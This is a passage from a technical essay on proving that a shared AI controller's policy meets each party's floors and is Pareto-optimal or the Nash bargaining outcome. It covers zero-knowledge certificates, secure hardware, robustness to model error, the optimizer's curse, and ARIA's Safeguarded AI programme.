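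*Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs* (Angel, Blumberg and colleagues, 2022) presents Otti, a compiler that produces such proofs for optimisation problems. For a linear program, Otti proves that the solution satisfies the constraints, that a dual solution satisfies its own constraints, and that the two have the same objective value. It doesn't prove that a solver ran correctly, which makes the statement much smaller. Compiling a solver for a problem with three variables and three equations took more than a million multiplications, while Otti expressed the check for a problem with 2,750 variables in 3.6 million constraints.

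For given weights, finding the best policy for a machine with 50 states and two actions per state is a linear program with 100 variables, well within what Angel and colleagues tested. A model with 10,000 states and five actions per state would have 50,000 variables, about 18 times as many as their largest example. The parties should also agree on the precision, because Otti rounds numbers and can treat a small enough gap as zero.

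Angel and colleagues assume that the inputs are available as commitments "by some means", and the prover sees all of them. A and B would therefore hide their rewards from each other but not from the selector. *A Verifiable Multiparty Computation Solver for the Assignment Problem* (2022) removes this weakness for a problem in air traffic management. Several computers find the best assignment together without learning each other's inputs, then use the committed inputs and a dual solution to prove that it is optimal. Producing the proof took less time than the optimisation. The parties must still trust the computers' operators not to pool what they know.

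In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that AI agents attach a proof of this kind to an action before they take it. The method translates a condition into a polynomial that equals 0 if the condition holds and is positive otherwise. An equation becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes a sum, and "or" becomes a product. A long list of conditions, such as the checker's five steps, reduces to the single claim that a total is 0, which a short cryptographic proof can confirm. The paper gives only a high-level outline, so the resources a full system would need are unknown. Gabbay also warns that such a certificate doesn't show that the specification is the right one.

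Some rewards depend on human judgement, for instance if A's staff rate the machine's work after each step. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, model such a judgement as an oracle, a source that a program can query but can't inspect. They prove that, in a standard idealised model, some claims about an oracle's answers have no zero-knowledge proof, even if the verifier can take much longer than the original computation. A verifier who doesn't trust the prover's account of the answers has to query the oracle directly, and those queries can reveal the secret.

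Digital signatures solve this problem. If A's staff sign each rating, the selector can prove to B that it used the signed ratings without revealing them. Everyone then has to trust the staff to sign only genuine ratings and to keep their signing key safe.

### Secret systems and secure hardware

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a project on privacy-preserving safety verification through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe in Birmingham and Yang Zhang at the CISPA Helmholtz Center lead the project. Another project in the programme, led by Markus Brill at Warwick, applies social choice theory to people's preferences about AI safety. ARIA's announcement of the projects includes no results, but two of the privacy project's leaders have published a method for this kind of verification.

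In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) show how to prove that a secret system meets a public specification. The owner seals the system's transitions and publishes a ranking function, which limits how many more times something unwanted can happen from each state. The owner then proves in zero knowledge that no sealed transition violates the ranking function. For systems described by linear rules, the proof uses Farkas' lemma, as do the certificates for reaching goals. The method can show that a protocol won't get stuck waiting, but it can't yet certify a bargain because it doesn't handle expected payoffs. Berrang and colleagues also warn that a public certificate can reveal the secret system, and they leave preventing such leaks as an open problem.

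If the policy is a secret neural network, the closest available proofs concern robustness. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026) proves that small changes to a particular input don't change a network's classification, without revealing the network's parameters. Its system handles 2.9 million parameters, while an earlier system for proving fairness, a related property, could handle only about 100. But robustness near one input is a much narrower claim than a Bellman inequality that holds in every state.

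Secure hardware can keep the inputs secret without a zero-knowledge proof. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. An auditor sends encrypted tests, and a developer sends an encrypted model. The hardware runs the tests and signs the result along with digital fingerprints of the model and the tests, so anyone can confirm which model produced the result.

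A and B could use the same method to run the five-step checker. They would upload their rewards, the selector would upload the certificate, and the hardware would sign the verdict. The overhead should be small, because the checker needs only a few million multiplications, and most of the prototype's overhead came from running a language model without a graphics processor (GPU).

| Work | What the researchers tested | Measured cost | What the parties must still trust |
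|---|---|---|---|
| Angel and colleagues | linear programs with up to 2,750 variables | proving took about 40 times as long as solving, on average; checking took under 1 second | the sealed inputs, the compiler and the cryptography |
| Berrang and colleagues | a connection protocol with up to about 33,000 states, described by linear rules | 1 minute to prove, 10 seconds to check | the specification and the cryptography |
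| Zhong and colleagues | a network with 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes to prove, 10 seconds to check | the choice of inputs and the cryptography |
| Schnabl and colleagues | safety tests on a language model with 8 billion parameters | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 without the protection and $0.12 on a GPU | the hardware's manufacturer |

The parties could repeat a hardware check on machines from several manufacturers, so that each can rely on a machine it trusts. But as Schnabl and colleagues point out, a flaw in any one of those machines could leak every party's secrets.

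### What no certificate settles

A commitment stops a party from changing the values it reported, but those values may have been false from the start. Suppose a repair is worth 6 to B, but B reports 3. As we saw, the selector may then choose a lottery whose true value to B is 5.33 instead of 4. Sealing the reported figure makes this kind of lie harder to catch, because A may know from experience that 3 is too low but can't see that B reported it.

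The incentive to lie comes from the bargaining rule. In 1979, Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian studied two people who report their own utility functions and then divide a single good by Nash's rule. The rule gives less to people who dislike risk, so each person does best by claiming not to mind risk at all, whatever the other reports. As a result, they split the good equally regardless of their real preferences.

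A trusted meter could sign rewards that are measurable, such as the number of jobs a tenant completes. An auditor could also open a random sample of the sealed rewards and compare them with the party's records. Neither method helps much when a reward describes how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another.

A stronger party can also change the disagreement point without lying about it. Suppose B's fallback is an old machine, worth 4 to B, that it rents from A. The Nash outcome is then (5, 6). If A cancels the rental before the negotiation, B's fallback falls to 0 and the outcome moves to (8, 4). Every number in the new certificate is true, yet A has gained 3 by making B's alternative worse. Nash analysed threats of this kind in 1953. The parties could agree to use the fallbacks they had on some earlier date, but they can't use a certificate to check whether that date is fair.

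The selector may also have written the world model. Leaving out the "repair" action would make the even lottery the Nash outcome, just as leaving fast-then-repair off the menu did. Anyone who knows the machine would notice the omission in a table with four rows, but they would be much less likely to notice it in a model with 10,000 states, and they couldn't notice it if the model were secret. I think the parties should therefore be able to read the model and add actions to it, even if they keep their rewards private.

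### Parties without technical staff

A small tenant may have nobody who can run a checker or read a world model. The simplest solution is a shared auditor, who sees everyone's rewards under a confidentiality agreement and runs the checker. This keeps A's rewards from B without any cryptography. But an auditor whom the selector chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A and B could instead appoint one auditor each and accept the policy only if both approve. That makes a false approval less likely, but two firms could then leak the parties' secrets.

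The parties also have to tell the auditor what to check. Even specialists can overlook the optimality half of a claim. *The Refutation Gap* reports that its authors' own software had three independent layers of checks on whether solutions worked, while 121 claims of optimality rested on a solver's unchecked output. An auditor who confirmed only the policy's payoffs would also leave its optimality unchecked.

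Independent checkers could let small parties check more themselves. A trade association could publish a checker, and a tenant would only have to download the files and run it. The tenant would still have to check its own entries, so the checker should display them in plain language. For B, it could show that the file lists B's value for a repair as 6, that the policy gives B a total of 4, and that no policy could give B more than 8.

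Even a party that accepts the checker's verdict may want to know why it received 4. In 2020, Arthur Boixel and Ulle Endriss proposed a way to answer such questions about elections. Their method starts from principles that the audience accepts, such as treating all voters alike. A program then looks for a small set of particular cases where applying those principles together implies the election's outcome. At least one voting rule must satisfy all the principles, because contradictory principles could justify any outcome.

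Nash's conditions can explain the outcome on the shared machine in a similar way:

1. The units don't matter, so we can measure A's gain in units of 6 and B's in units of 4. Fast-then-repair then gives each party 1, and no policy gives them more than 2 in total.
2. Imagine a machine that could divide those 2 units between the parties in any way. A and B would be in identical positions, so they should gain equally, and wasting nothing means that each gets 1.
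3. The real machine offers fewer choices, but it still offers that one. Taking away options that nobody chose shouldn't change the result.

B may prefer the shorter answer that no other policy raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. For example, switching to the 80:20 lottery would raise B's gain by 20% and lower A's by 20%.

Both explanations rely on the limit of 2 units, so B still needs the certificate or an auditor who has checked it. B may also reject one of the principles. For example, if B prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B would object to the principle used in the third step, which that rule violates.

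## What survives when the world model is wrong

Even a model that every party has read can be wrong. In the model of the shared machine, each repair is worth 6 to B, but suppose the true value is r.

### One wrong reward

Under fast-then-repair, B receives r on every other step, starting with the second. These rewards are worth r × (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …) = 2r/3, so the policy yields (8, 2r/3). The always-slow and fast-then-run-on policies never repair the machine, so they still yield (2, 8) and (10, 0).

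The floors are 2 for A and 0 for B. A gets 8 whatever r is, which is above its floor, and B gets 2r/3, which meets its floor whenever r is at least 0.

To check whether fast-then-repair is Pareto-optimal, we compare it with lotteries over the other two policies, whose payoffs always total 10. The payoffs of fast-then-repair total 8 + 2r/3. When r is at least 3, this total is at least 10, so none of these lotteries dominates it. When r is smaller, it is dominated by a lottery that picks fast-then-run-on with probability 3/4 and always slow with probability 1/4, which gives (8, 2).

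For the Nash claim, the gains are 6 and 2r/3, so the weights are 1/6 and 3/(2r). Fast-then-run-on has a test value of 8/6, which is below the limit of 2. Always slow has a test value of 8 × 3/(2r) = 12/r, which is within the limit only if r is at least 6.

The last threshold equals the model's figure, so the slightest overestimate of r makes the Nash claim false. This fragility is specific to the example, where the Nash weights for fast-then-repair are in the ratio 2/3, at the end of the range that fits that corner of the triangle. If A's fallback were worth 4 instead of 2, the Nash claim would hold until r fell below 4.8.

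| True r | Payoffs (A, B) | Floors hold | Pareto-optimal | Nash outcome | Shortfall from the largest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (8, 4.67) | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| 6 | (8, 4) | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| 5.9 | (8, 3.93) | yes | yes | no | 0.03% |
| 5 | (8, 3.33) | yes | yes | no | 2.8% |
| 3 | (8, 2) | yes | yes | no | 25% |
| 2 | (8, 1.33) | yes | no | no | 50% |

The claim becomes false as soon as r falls below 6, but the shortfall in the product grows slowly at first. For r between 3 and 6, the shortfall is ((6 − r)/6)² of the largest product. When r is 5, that is about 2.8%, so a selector who claims only that the product is within 3% of the largest is still right.

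The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery is more fragile. It picks fast-then-repair with probability 0.8, which gives A and B equal fractions of their ideal gains only if r is exactly 6. Any error in r makes the claim false, because the outcome lies partway along an edge that moves with r.

The choice of weights also affects how much error a proof of Pareto optimality can tolerate. With weights (2, 3), fast-then-repair scores 16 + 2r against a limit of 28, so the proof fails when r is below 6. With weights (2, 1), at the other end of the valid range, it also fails below 6. With weights (1, 1), it works for every r down to 3. A selector who wants a proof that tolerates more error should therefore take weights from the middle of the range, although Nash's rule doesn't allow that choice.

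### Why caution helps only the floors

A floor claim needs a lower bound on what one policy achieves. If an engineer knows only that a repair is worth at least 5 to B, the engineer can enter 5 in the model, and the floor proof will hold for any true value of 5 or more. The same approach works for uncertain transition probabilities. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes the standard method, which calculates the policy's value using the worst probabilities in an allowed set. That value is a guaranteed minimum for every model in the set.

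An optimality claim also needs an upper bound on the payoffs of every rival policy, and cautiously low reward estimates can understate those payoffs. Let x be A's true reward for running a worn machine, which is 4 in the model. Fast-then-repair never runs a worn machine, so its payoffs don't depend on x, but fast-then-run-on gives A 6 + x. If x is above 8, fast-then-run-on scores more than 28 with weights (2, 3), and fast-then-repair is neither Pareto-optimal nor the Nash outcome. Entering a low figure for x to be safe would hide this.

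Experience won't correct the mistake either, because the controller never runs a worn machine and so nobody learns x. Once the controller is running, B will learn what repairs are really worth, and both parties can see whether their floors hold.

### A certified worst-case regret

The selector can combine the two kinds of bound to limit regret, the amount by which the best policy for the true model would have outscored the chosen one. If h satisfies the Bellman inequalities in every model in some set, and the chosen policy scores at least ℓ in each, then the policy's regret is at most h(s₀) − ℓ whenever the true model is in the set.

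Suppose r is between 5 and 7, and the weights are (2, 3). The values h(normal) = 30 and h(worn) = 36 satisfy the inequalities for r = 7, and therefore for every smaller r. Fast-then-repair scores at least 16 + 2 × 5 = 26, so its regret is at most 30 − 26 = 4.

This bound is loose because the 30 is calculated with r = 7 and the 26 with r = 5. Comparing policies at the same value of r gives a tighter bound. At r = 5, the best score is 28 and the regret is 2. At r = 7, fast-then-repair is the best policy and the regret is 0. For any fixed rival, the difference in scores is linear in r. The regret is the largest of these differences, so it is convex in r and reaches its maximum at an end of the interval. Two certificates, one for each end, therefore prove that the regret is at most 2 for every r in between. With k uncertain rewards, the selector may need a certificate for each of the 2ᵏ combinations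 of extremes.

Errors in the transition probabilities need a different argument, because payoffs aren't linear in them. Suppose each action may send the machine to the unexpected state up to 10% of the time. With the original rewards, h(normal) = 28 and h(worn) = 32, so moving 10% of the probability from one state to the other changes the average of h by at most 0.4, or 0.2 after discounting. No inequality then fails by more than 0.2. The usual correction is to divide this error by 1 − γ, which gives 0.4 and raises the limit on every policy to 28.4. The same reasoning lowers the guaranteed score of fast-then-repair to 27.6, so its regret is at most 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same error and spread of values, the regret bound would be about 79.

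These proofs assume that the true model is in the set. If the machine can break down in a way that nobody described, the bound does not cover that breakdown.

### Pareto-optimal for a set of models

Regret depends on the weights, so parties who haven't agreed on weights may want a version of Pareto optimality that applies to a set of models. Researchers have proposed several such versions. Suppose r could be anything from 2 to 6.

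| Definition | Fast, then repair: (8, 2r/3) | 3:1 lottery between fast-then-run-on and always slow: (8, 2) | Always slow: (2, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal when each party counts its own worst case | no | yes | yes |
| Pareto-optimal in every model | no | no | yes |
| Undominated across the whole set | yes | yes | yes |

Under the first definition, fast-then-repair counts as (8, 1.33), so the lottery dominates it. This protects B but gives up a gain of 2 units if r turns out to be 6.

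Requiring Pareto optimality in every model is much stricter. Only two policies pass, "always slow" and "fast-then-run-on", and each leaves one party with no more than its fallback. Other problems may have no policy that passes.

One policy dominates another across the whole set if it is at least as good for every party in every model and better for some party in some model. *Dominance for multi-objective robust optimization concepts* calls a choice that nothing dominates "multi-scenario efficient" and treats each party's payoff in each model as a separate objective, so the usual weighted sums apply. We can certify fast-then-repair by averaging the models with r = 2 and r = 6, which gives r = 4. With equal weights, it scores 10.67 and every other policy scores less, so nothing dominates it across the set. But nothing dominates the lottery either, even though it would waste 2 units if r were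 6, so this test leaves the selector a lot of freedom.

A policy with the best worst case can still be worse than another policy in some scenarios and better in none. Iancu and Trichakis (2014) showed this in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* for linear problems with a single objective and uncertain data. Standard robust optimisation can return such a solution because it optimises only the worst case. They also require that no other solution dominate the chosen one in this way, and their test for this is about as hard as solving the original problem.

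*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to sequential decisions. In its example, one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. If ξ is 0, neither action earns anything, so every policy has the same worst case. For any other ξ, the second action is better. The paper proves that there is always a policy that has the best worst case and that no other policy dominates across the set. Finding one takes little more computation than optimizing the worst case alone. The results assume that the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others, and they cover only one objective. For several parties, the selector could apply them to a weighted sum of the parties' objectives.

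Judging a policy by each party's separate worst case can be too pessimistic when one unknown affects everyone. Suppose policy X gives (2, 8) in one model and (8, 2) in another, while policy Y gives (3, 3) in both. Taken separately, the parties' worst cases under X are (2, 2), so Y seems to dominate X, although X gives (2, 2) in neither model. Ehrgott, Ide and Schöbel (2014) avoid this in *Minmax robustness for multi-objective optimization problems* by comparing sets of outcomes. Under their definition, Y beats X only if every outcome Y might produce dominates some outcome X might produce. Since (3, 3) dominates neither (2, 8) nor (8, 2), Y doesn't beat X. Bokrantz and Fredriksson (2017) study proton therapy for cancer in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization*. They find that guarding against each objective's worst case separately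 sacrifices quality under errors that can occur to protect against combinations that can't.

Under the set-based definition, weights can't certify every efficient policy. Without uncertainty, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum when lotteries are allowed, but Bokrantz and Fredriksson show that this fails for sets of outcomes. In their example, one choice costs two parties (1, 4), (1, 1) or (4, 1), depending on the model. Another costs (0, 2), (2, 2) or (2, 0). The first is robustly efficient, because (2, 2) isn't an improvement on any of its outcomes, and the same is true of every mixture of the two. Yet for any weights that add up to 1, the worst-case weighted cost is 2 for the second choice and at least 2.5 for the first. So no weights can certify the first choice, and neither can any other convex way of combining the costs that rises whenever both costs rise.

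### Intervals for the transition probabilities

*Interval Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives* notes that sensor noise and statistical error make exact transition probabilities impossible to obtain. An interval MDP instead gives a range for each probability. In *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017) look for a policy that meets several bounds at once for every choice of probabilities within those ranges.

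In one small example, the first action earns 3 and reaches a target with probability at least 1/3. The second earns only 1 but reaches the target with probability at least 2/5. Mixing them evenly guarantees a reward of 2 and a probability of at least 11/30. The frontier consists of such guarantees, so it uses each objective's own worst case.

Hahn and colleagues prove that finding a policy that meets all the bounds is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Their approximate method still took seconds on a robot model with 204 states. One policy was meant to reach the target with probability at least 0.95 in an expected 50 steps or fewer, and another with probability at least 0.66 in an expected 25 or fewer. Each policy's results over 500 simulated runs agreed with its bounds.

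One step of the method treats the worst case of a weighted sum as the weighted sum of the separate worst cases, but the two can differ. For example, an action might reach A's goal with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise reach B's. The two probabilities always total 1, but each party is guaranteed only 0.4, for a total of 0.8. A method that evaluates both parties at the same worst point might report guarantees of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, but A's guarantee fails if the true probability of reaching A's goal is 0.4. A checker should therefore confirm each party's bound separately.

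### The optimizer's curse

When we choose the policy that scores highest in an estimated model, its score will overstate its true value on average, even if the estimate for each policy is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three policies are all worth 0, and our estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average about 0.85. With ten policies, it will average about 1.54.

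Suppose a repair is really worth 3 to B, and a study reports its value as 0 or 6 with equal probability, so the study is right on average. A selector who maximises the total payoff will install fast-then-repair after a report of 6 and claim a total of 12. After a report of 0, the selector will install always slow and claim 10. The claims average 11, but the true total is 10 in both cases.

A certificate can't show this, because the selector computes the dual bound from the same model. After a report of 6, the optimality gap is still zero, but B receives 2 instead of the promised 4.

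Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what we would have expected before seeing the data, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. The parties could also withhold some data from the selector and use it to re-estimate the chosen policy's payoffs. This gives an unbiased figure for the floors, since the withheld data wasn't used to choose the policy. Re-estimating doesn't restore the optimality claim, which would require new upper bounds for all the rival policies.

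### Parties with different models

So far the parties have shared one set of models, but they may hold different beliefs and refuse to change them. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, defines a policy as Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better for every party when each uses its own model. This is the weak form of Pareto optimality. He proves that a policy with full memory qualifies exactly when there are non-negative weights w_A and w_B, not both zero, such that at every step it maximises

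w_A × P_A × (A's expected payoff in A's model) + w_B × P_B × (B's expected payoff in B's model).

Here P_A is the probability that A's model assigned to everything the controller has observed so far, given the actions it took, and P_B is the same for B's model. Both expectations are conditional on those observations. Over time, the policy gives more weight to the party whose model predicted better.

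In the proof, an imaginary coin flip before the first step determines whose model is true and whose payoff counts. A policy that maximises the weighted sum is optimal for the single problem this creates. As the controller observes the world, it updates its belief about the coin by Bayes' rule, which changes the weights. If A and B hold the same beliefs, P_A and P_B are always equal, so the weights stay fixed and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

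*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. No policy with fixed weights gives them both 27. Desai, Critch and Russell developed the approach further in 2018 and observed the weights shift in a simple simulated agent.

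The same thing can happen on the shared machine. Suppose A thinks the chance of a hot summer is 80% and B thinks it is 20%. The weather doesn't affect the machine, but before the first step the controller will learn whether the summer will be hot.

| Policy | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, then repair | 8 | 4 |
| If hot, fast then run on; if cool, always slow | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 |

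Both parties prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the weather. With equal starting weights, a hot summer makes A's weight four times B's, and fast-then-run-on is best for that ratio. A cool summer does the reverse. The weights are positive, so the bet is fully Pareto-optimal by the parties' own beliefs. If A had put the chance of a hot summer at 55% and B at 45%, the ratio would have moved only to 1.22 or 0.82, and fast-then-repair would have remained best either way. But small disagreements add up if they recur. If the parties disagreed by that much about each day's weather, four more hot days than cool ones would make A's weight more than twice B's.

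A checker can verify such a policy with a single value function for the imaginary problem. The state must also record how well each party has predicted, which can make the model much larger.

### Agreement that rests on disagreement

The bet looks worse than fast-then-repair to anyone who uses a single belief to evaluate both payoffs. If the chance of a hot summer is p, the bet's expected payoffs are (2 + 8p, 8 − 8p), which total 10, while those of fast-then-repair total 12. At p = 1/2, the bet yields (6, 4), the same as the wasteful even lottery between the same policies. A and B both chose the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the chance of a hot summer.

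The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". In his view, agreement deserves respect when people share reasons for it. Here, people agree only because their opposite beliefs cancel out their opposite interests, so their agreement gives an outsider no reason to think the policy is good.

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014), Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler turned this objection into a test. A change counts as an improvement only if every party affected prefers it by its own beliefs and there is also some single belief under which they would all prefer it. A prefers the bet to fast-then-repair only if p is above 3/4, and B only if p is below 1/2, so no single belief would make both prefer it and the bet fails the test. Every other policy that uses the weather fails too, because the total payoff can't exceed 12 under any single belief.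 The original certificate with weights (1, 1) therefore still rules out any improvement on fast-then-repair under this test.

Defenders of the bet can reply that both parties know what the other believes and still want it, as Critch explicitly assumes. A selector who refuses the bet overrules both parties because of a belief that neither holds. Refusing could also make a shared system less attractive to them. Critch worries that parties who find a shared system unattractive will build competing ones, and rival states might then neglect safety as they race each other.

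The reply is weaker if the parties can't know each other's evidence. B may think a hot summer is unlikely only because it hasn't seen A's forecast. Critch lists this as an open problem and suggests that parties might trade information for influence over the policy. Under his theorem, each party also has a reason to misreport its beliefs, just as parties have a reason to misreport their payoffs under bargaining rules. Once a hot summer has arrived, B gets nothing and will want to leave the agreement. Critch and Russell accept that the benefits depend on the parties keeping to the contract after they know who won.

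A weakness of the no-betting test is that both parties may find its single belief absurd. In the same year, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong proposed a criterion that considers only beliefs between those of the parties. Under this criterion, an outcome is inefficient if it is wasteful under every one of those beliefs. The bet fails this test too, because for every p from 0.2 to 0.8, some policy that ignores the weather is better for both A and B.

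The parties' consent seems to justify allowing bets in a shared AI system, but not letting the policy make them without telling the parties. A certificate of Pareto optimality should state whose beliefs it uses, and a floor should hold in every party's model. In A's model, the bet is worth only 1.6 to B. If A and B still want to gamble on the summer, they can each bet money they can afford to lose and let the machine go fast and then repair.

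## Whether guaranteed-safe AI needs proofs of efficiency

Slightly overestimating a repair's value makes the Nash claim false, but both floors still hold. This is a reason to prove only the floors. A and B also have reasons to want more proved, and the designers of guaranteed-safe AI haven't settled the question.

### What the designers asked for

Dalrymple and colleagues require a quantitative guarantee that the system meets its specification, which should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk. They don't require the policy to be the best available, but they allow a specification that does. They use "safety" broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, and the function ψ that scores a policy could be defined to equal 1 only when the policy is Pareto-optimal.

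*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a 2022 draft by David Dalrymple (davidad), had already described a system that chooses policies by bargaining. Dalrymple now calls the draft largely outdated. AI services would build a world model and help people express what they want, and reinforcement learning would find policies that do well under various weightings of those wishes. A "bargaining solver" would then calculate what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and select a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution. Stakeholders would receive reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, then decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by a weighted majority vote.

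In this design, a model checker would prove bounds on how the policy performs against the safety criteria, but davidad doesn't ask for a proof that the bargaining solver chose correctly. He wanted criteria that limit the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living.

His later thesis for the *Safeguarded AI* programme keeps the same division. Certificates would bound the probability of harm, while researchers would compare a controller's performance with that of uncertified controllers. A separate group would suggest bargaining solutions. But ARIA planned a specification language that could express regret, and its list of useful certificates includes branch-and-bound certificates, which can prove that a choice is optimal. The same tools might therefore have been able to bound a policy's optimality gap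 as well as its probability of harm.

In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million to two to six teams for work on the programme's social side. The call suggested research on "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders with irreconcilable goals and attitudes to risk, and on how to explore the Pareto frontier and find a policy that implements the bargain. This went beyond the 2024 definition, because the policy would have to be the one the bargaining rule selects. But a method for finding that policy wouldn't satisfy a party who distrusts whoever runs it.

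ARIA has since redirected the programme. Frontier AI advanced faster than ARIA had projected, so ARIA decided to expand its general tools for mathematical proof instead of funding specialised AI systems that would use them. It also cancelled a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications and moved its applications work to cybersecurity. An updated thesis in May 2026 reflects this focus. Eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Dalrymple has become an adviser, and Nora Ammann has replaced him as director.

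ARIA's current description of the programme doesn't mention bargaining. This omission doesn't mean the agency has rejected efficiency proofs, since proving that software is secure rarely involves dividing gains between parties. ARIA still lists balancing an electricity grid and managing supply chains as possible demonstrations, and in those fields it would again have to consider whether to require proofs of efficiency.

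### Settling for a policy that everyone accepts

Some ARIA-funded research looks only for a policy that nobody rejects. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, consider a developer who has a fixed menu of options and needs every stakeholder's approval. Each stakeholder accepts a lottery over the menu if its expected value to them reaches their minimum. The developer doesn't know the values or the minimums, and can only ask a stakeholder whether they accept a proposed lottery.

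Suppose the menu contains the shared machine's three policies, and A's minimum is 4 while B's is 3. The algorithm first queries A about each policy. A rejects always slow, which is worth 2 to it, and accepts the other two. The algorithm then mixes always slow with each accepted policy and narrows down the probability at which A's answer changes. A starts to accept at a 25% chance of fast-then-run-on in the first mixture and at a 33% chance of fast-then-repair in the second. These two points determine the line that separates the lotteries A accepts from those it rejects.

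With m options, the algorithm needs up to m − 1 such points for each stakeholder, and finding each one takes a number of questions proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the precision of the values. To ask fewer questions, it learns a stakeholder's line only after that stakeholder rejects a proposal. It then proposes a lottery that satisfies every line it has learned, repeating until everyone accepts or no such lottery exists. A randomised version learns only a small fraction of the lines on average when stakeholders greatly outnumber options. For any method that is always correct, the worst-case number of questions grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders.

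If no lottery is acceptable, the algorithm can identify a group of stakeholders, no larger than the number of options, whose demands conflict. For example, A and B would form such a group if A insisted on 8 and B on 5. Choo and colleagues suggest that the developer then improve the menu instead of searching longer for a compromise.

They assume that stakeholders answer truthfully, and they don't try to find the best acceptable lottery. When several lotteries are acceptable, their deterministic algorithm gives as much probability as it can to the first option on the menu, then to the second, and so on. On the shared machine, the outcome therefore depends on which policy is listed first.

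| First policy on the menu | Lottery the algorithm returns | Payoffs (A, B) | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 75% always slow, 25% fast-then-run-on | (4, 6) | no |
| Fast, then run on | 62.5% fast-then-run-on, 37.5% always slow | (7, 3) | no |
| Fast, then repair | fast-then-repair only | (8, 4) | yes |

All three results meet both minimums, but the first two lie on the bottom edge of the triangle, as the even lottery does. When always slow comes first on the menu, the algorithm can keep it as likely as possible by adding just enough of A's favourite policy to meet A's minimum, so it never uses fast-then-repair. Whoever writes the menu can therefore decide who gains, and can waste part of the total while still meeting everyone's minimum.

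On the other hand, stakeholders have to disclose much less for this method than for an efficiency proof. They only have to say whether they accept a proposal and never have to reveal their rewards.

### The case for constraints alone

A bridge that carries its load with a good margin is safe even if a better design exists. Many safety standards work the same way. For example, ARIA's call proposes evaluating AI systems with societal risk curves, which can limit how often accidents of each size may happen. A regulator can check one design against that limit without considering any others.

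But some safety rules compare alternatives. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", so a factory that meets a numerical limit may still have to install a cheap guard that reduces the risk further. If A's and B's payoffs measured the safety of two groups of people, a dominated policy would expose one group to extra danger without helping the other. Limits are enough for outcomes that everyone agrees to keep below a fixed probability, but they are less convincing where the designer chooses who bears the remaining risk.

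Supporters of constraints can also object that ruling out every other policy is difficult. This objection is weak for a small MDP that allows lotteries, but much stronger if the parties forbid lotteries, the model is too large to list, or the parties won't share their rewards.

The optimizer's curse is a more serious objection, because maximisation favours policies whose value the model overestimates. Suppose the model assigns A a reward of 7 for each step of running a worn machine, when the true reward is 4. Fast-then-run-on then appears to be worth (13, 0), the highest total available. A selector who maximises the total will install it, and a correct checker will accept the proof. The policy is actually worth (10, 0), so B gets nothing and the total is 2 less than under fast-then-repair.

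The alternative is satisficing, Herbert Simon's 1950s term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Floors are a satisficing standard, but they don't prevent maximisation. If the only floors are 2 for A and 0 for B, fast-then-run-on meets them, and a powerful optimiser may well return it. A satisficing specification makes the system safer from model errors only if the search is also restrained.

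A commenter on the 2022 post hoped that conservative proofs might permit only some new, milder kind of optimisation, and believed davidad had agreed that a small example should be possible. But the commenter also pointed out that any system able to find a suitable policy puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. This applies equally to a theorem about floors, since a policy can pass because the model omits the harm the policy does. The danger is greatest when the floors are so demanding that few policies pass.

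In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise form of restraint, the quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution over policies that people consider fairly safe, such as those human operators would use. It ranks the policies by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so no policy becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose one in 10,000 of the operators' policies would exploit a flaw in the model and ruin the machine. With q = 1%, a quantilizer would pick such a policy at most 1% of the time. A maximiser would always pick one if it had the highest score.

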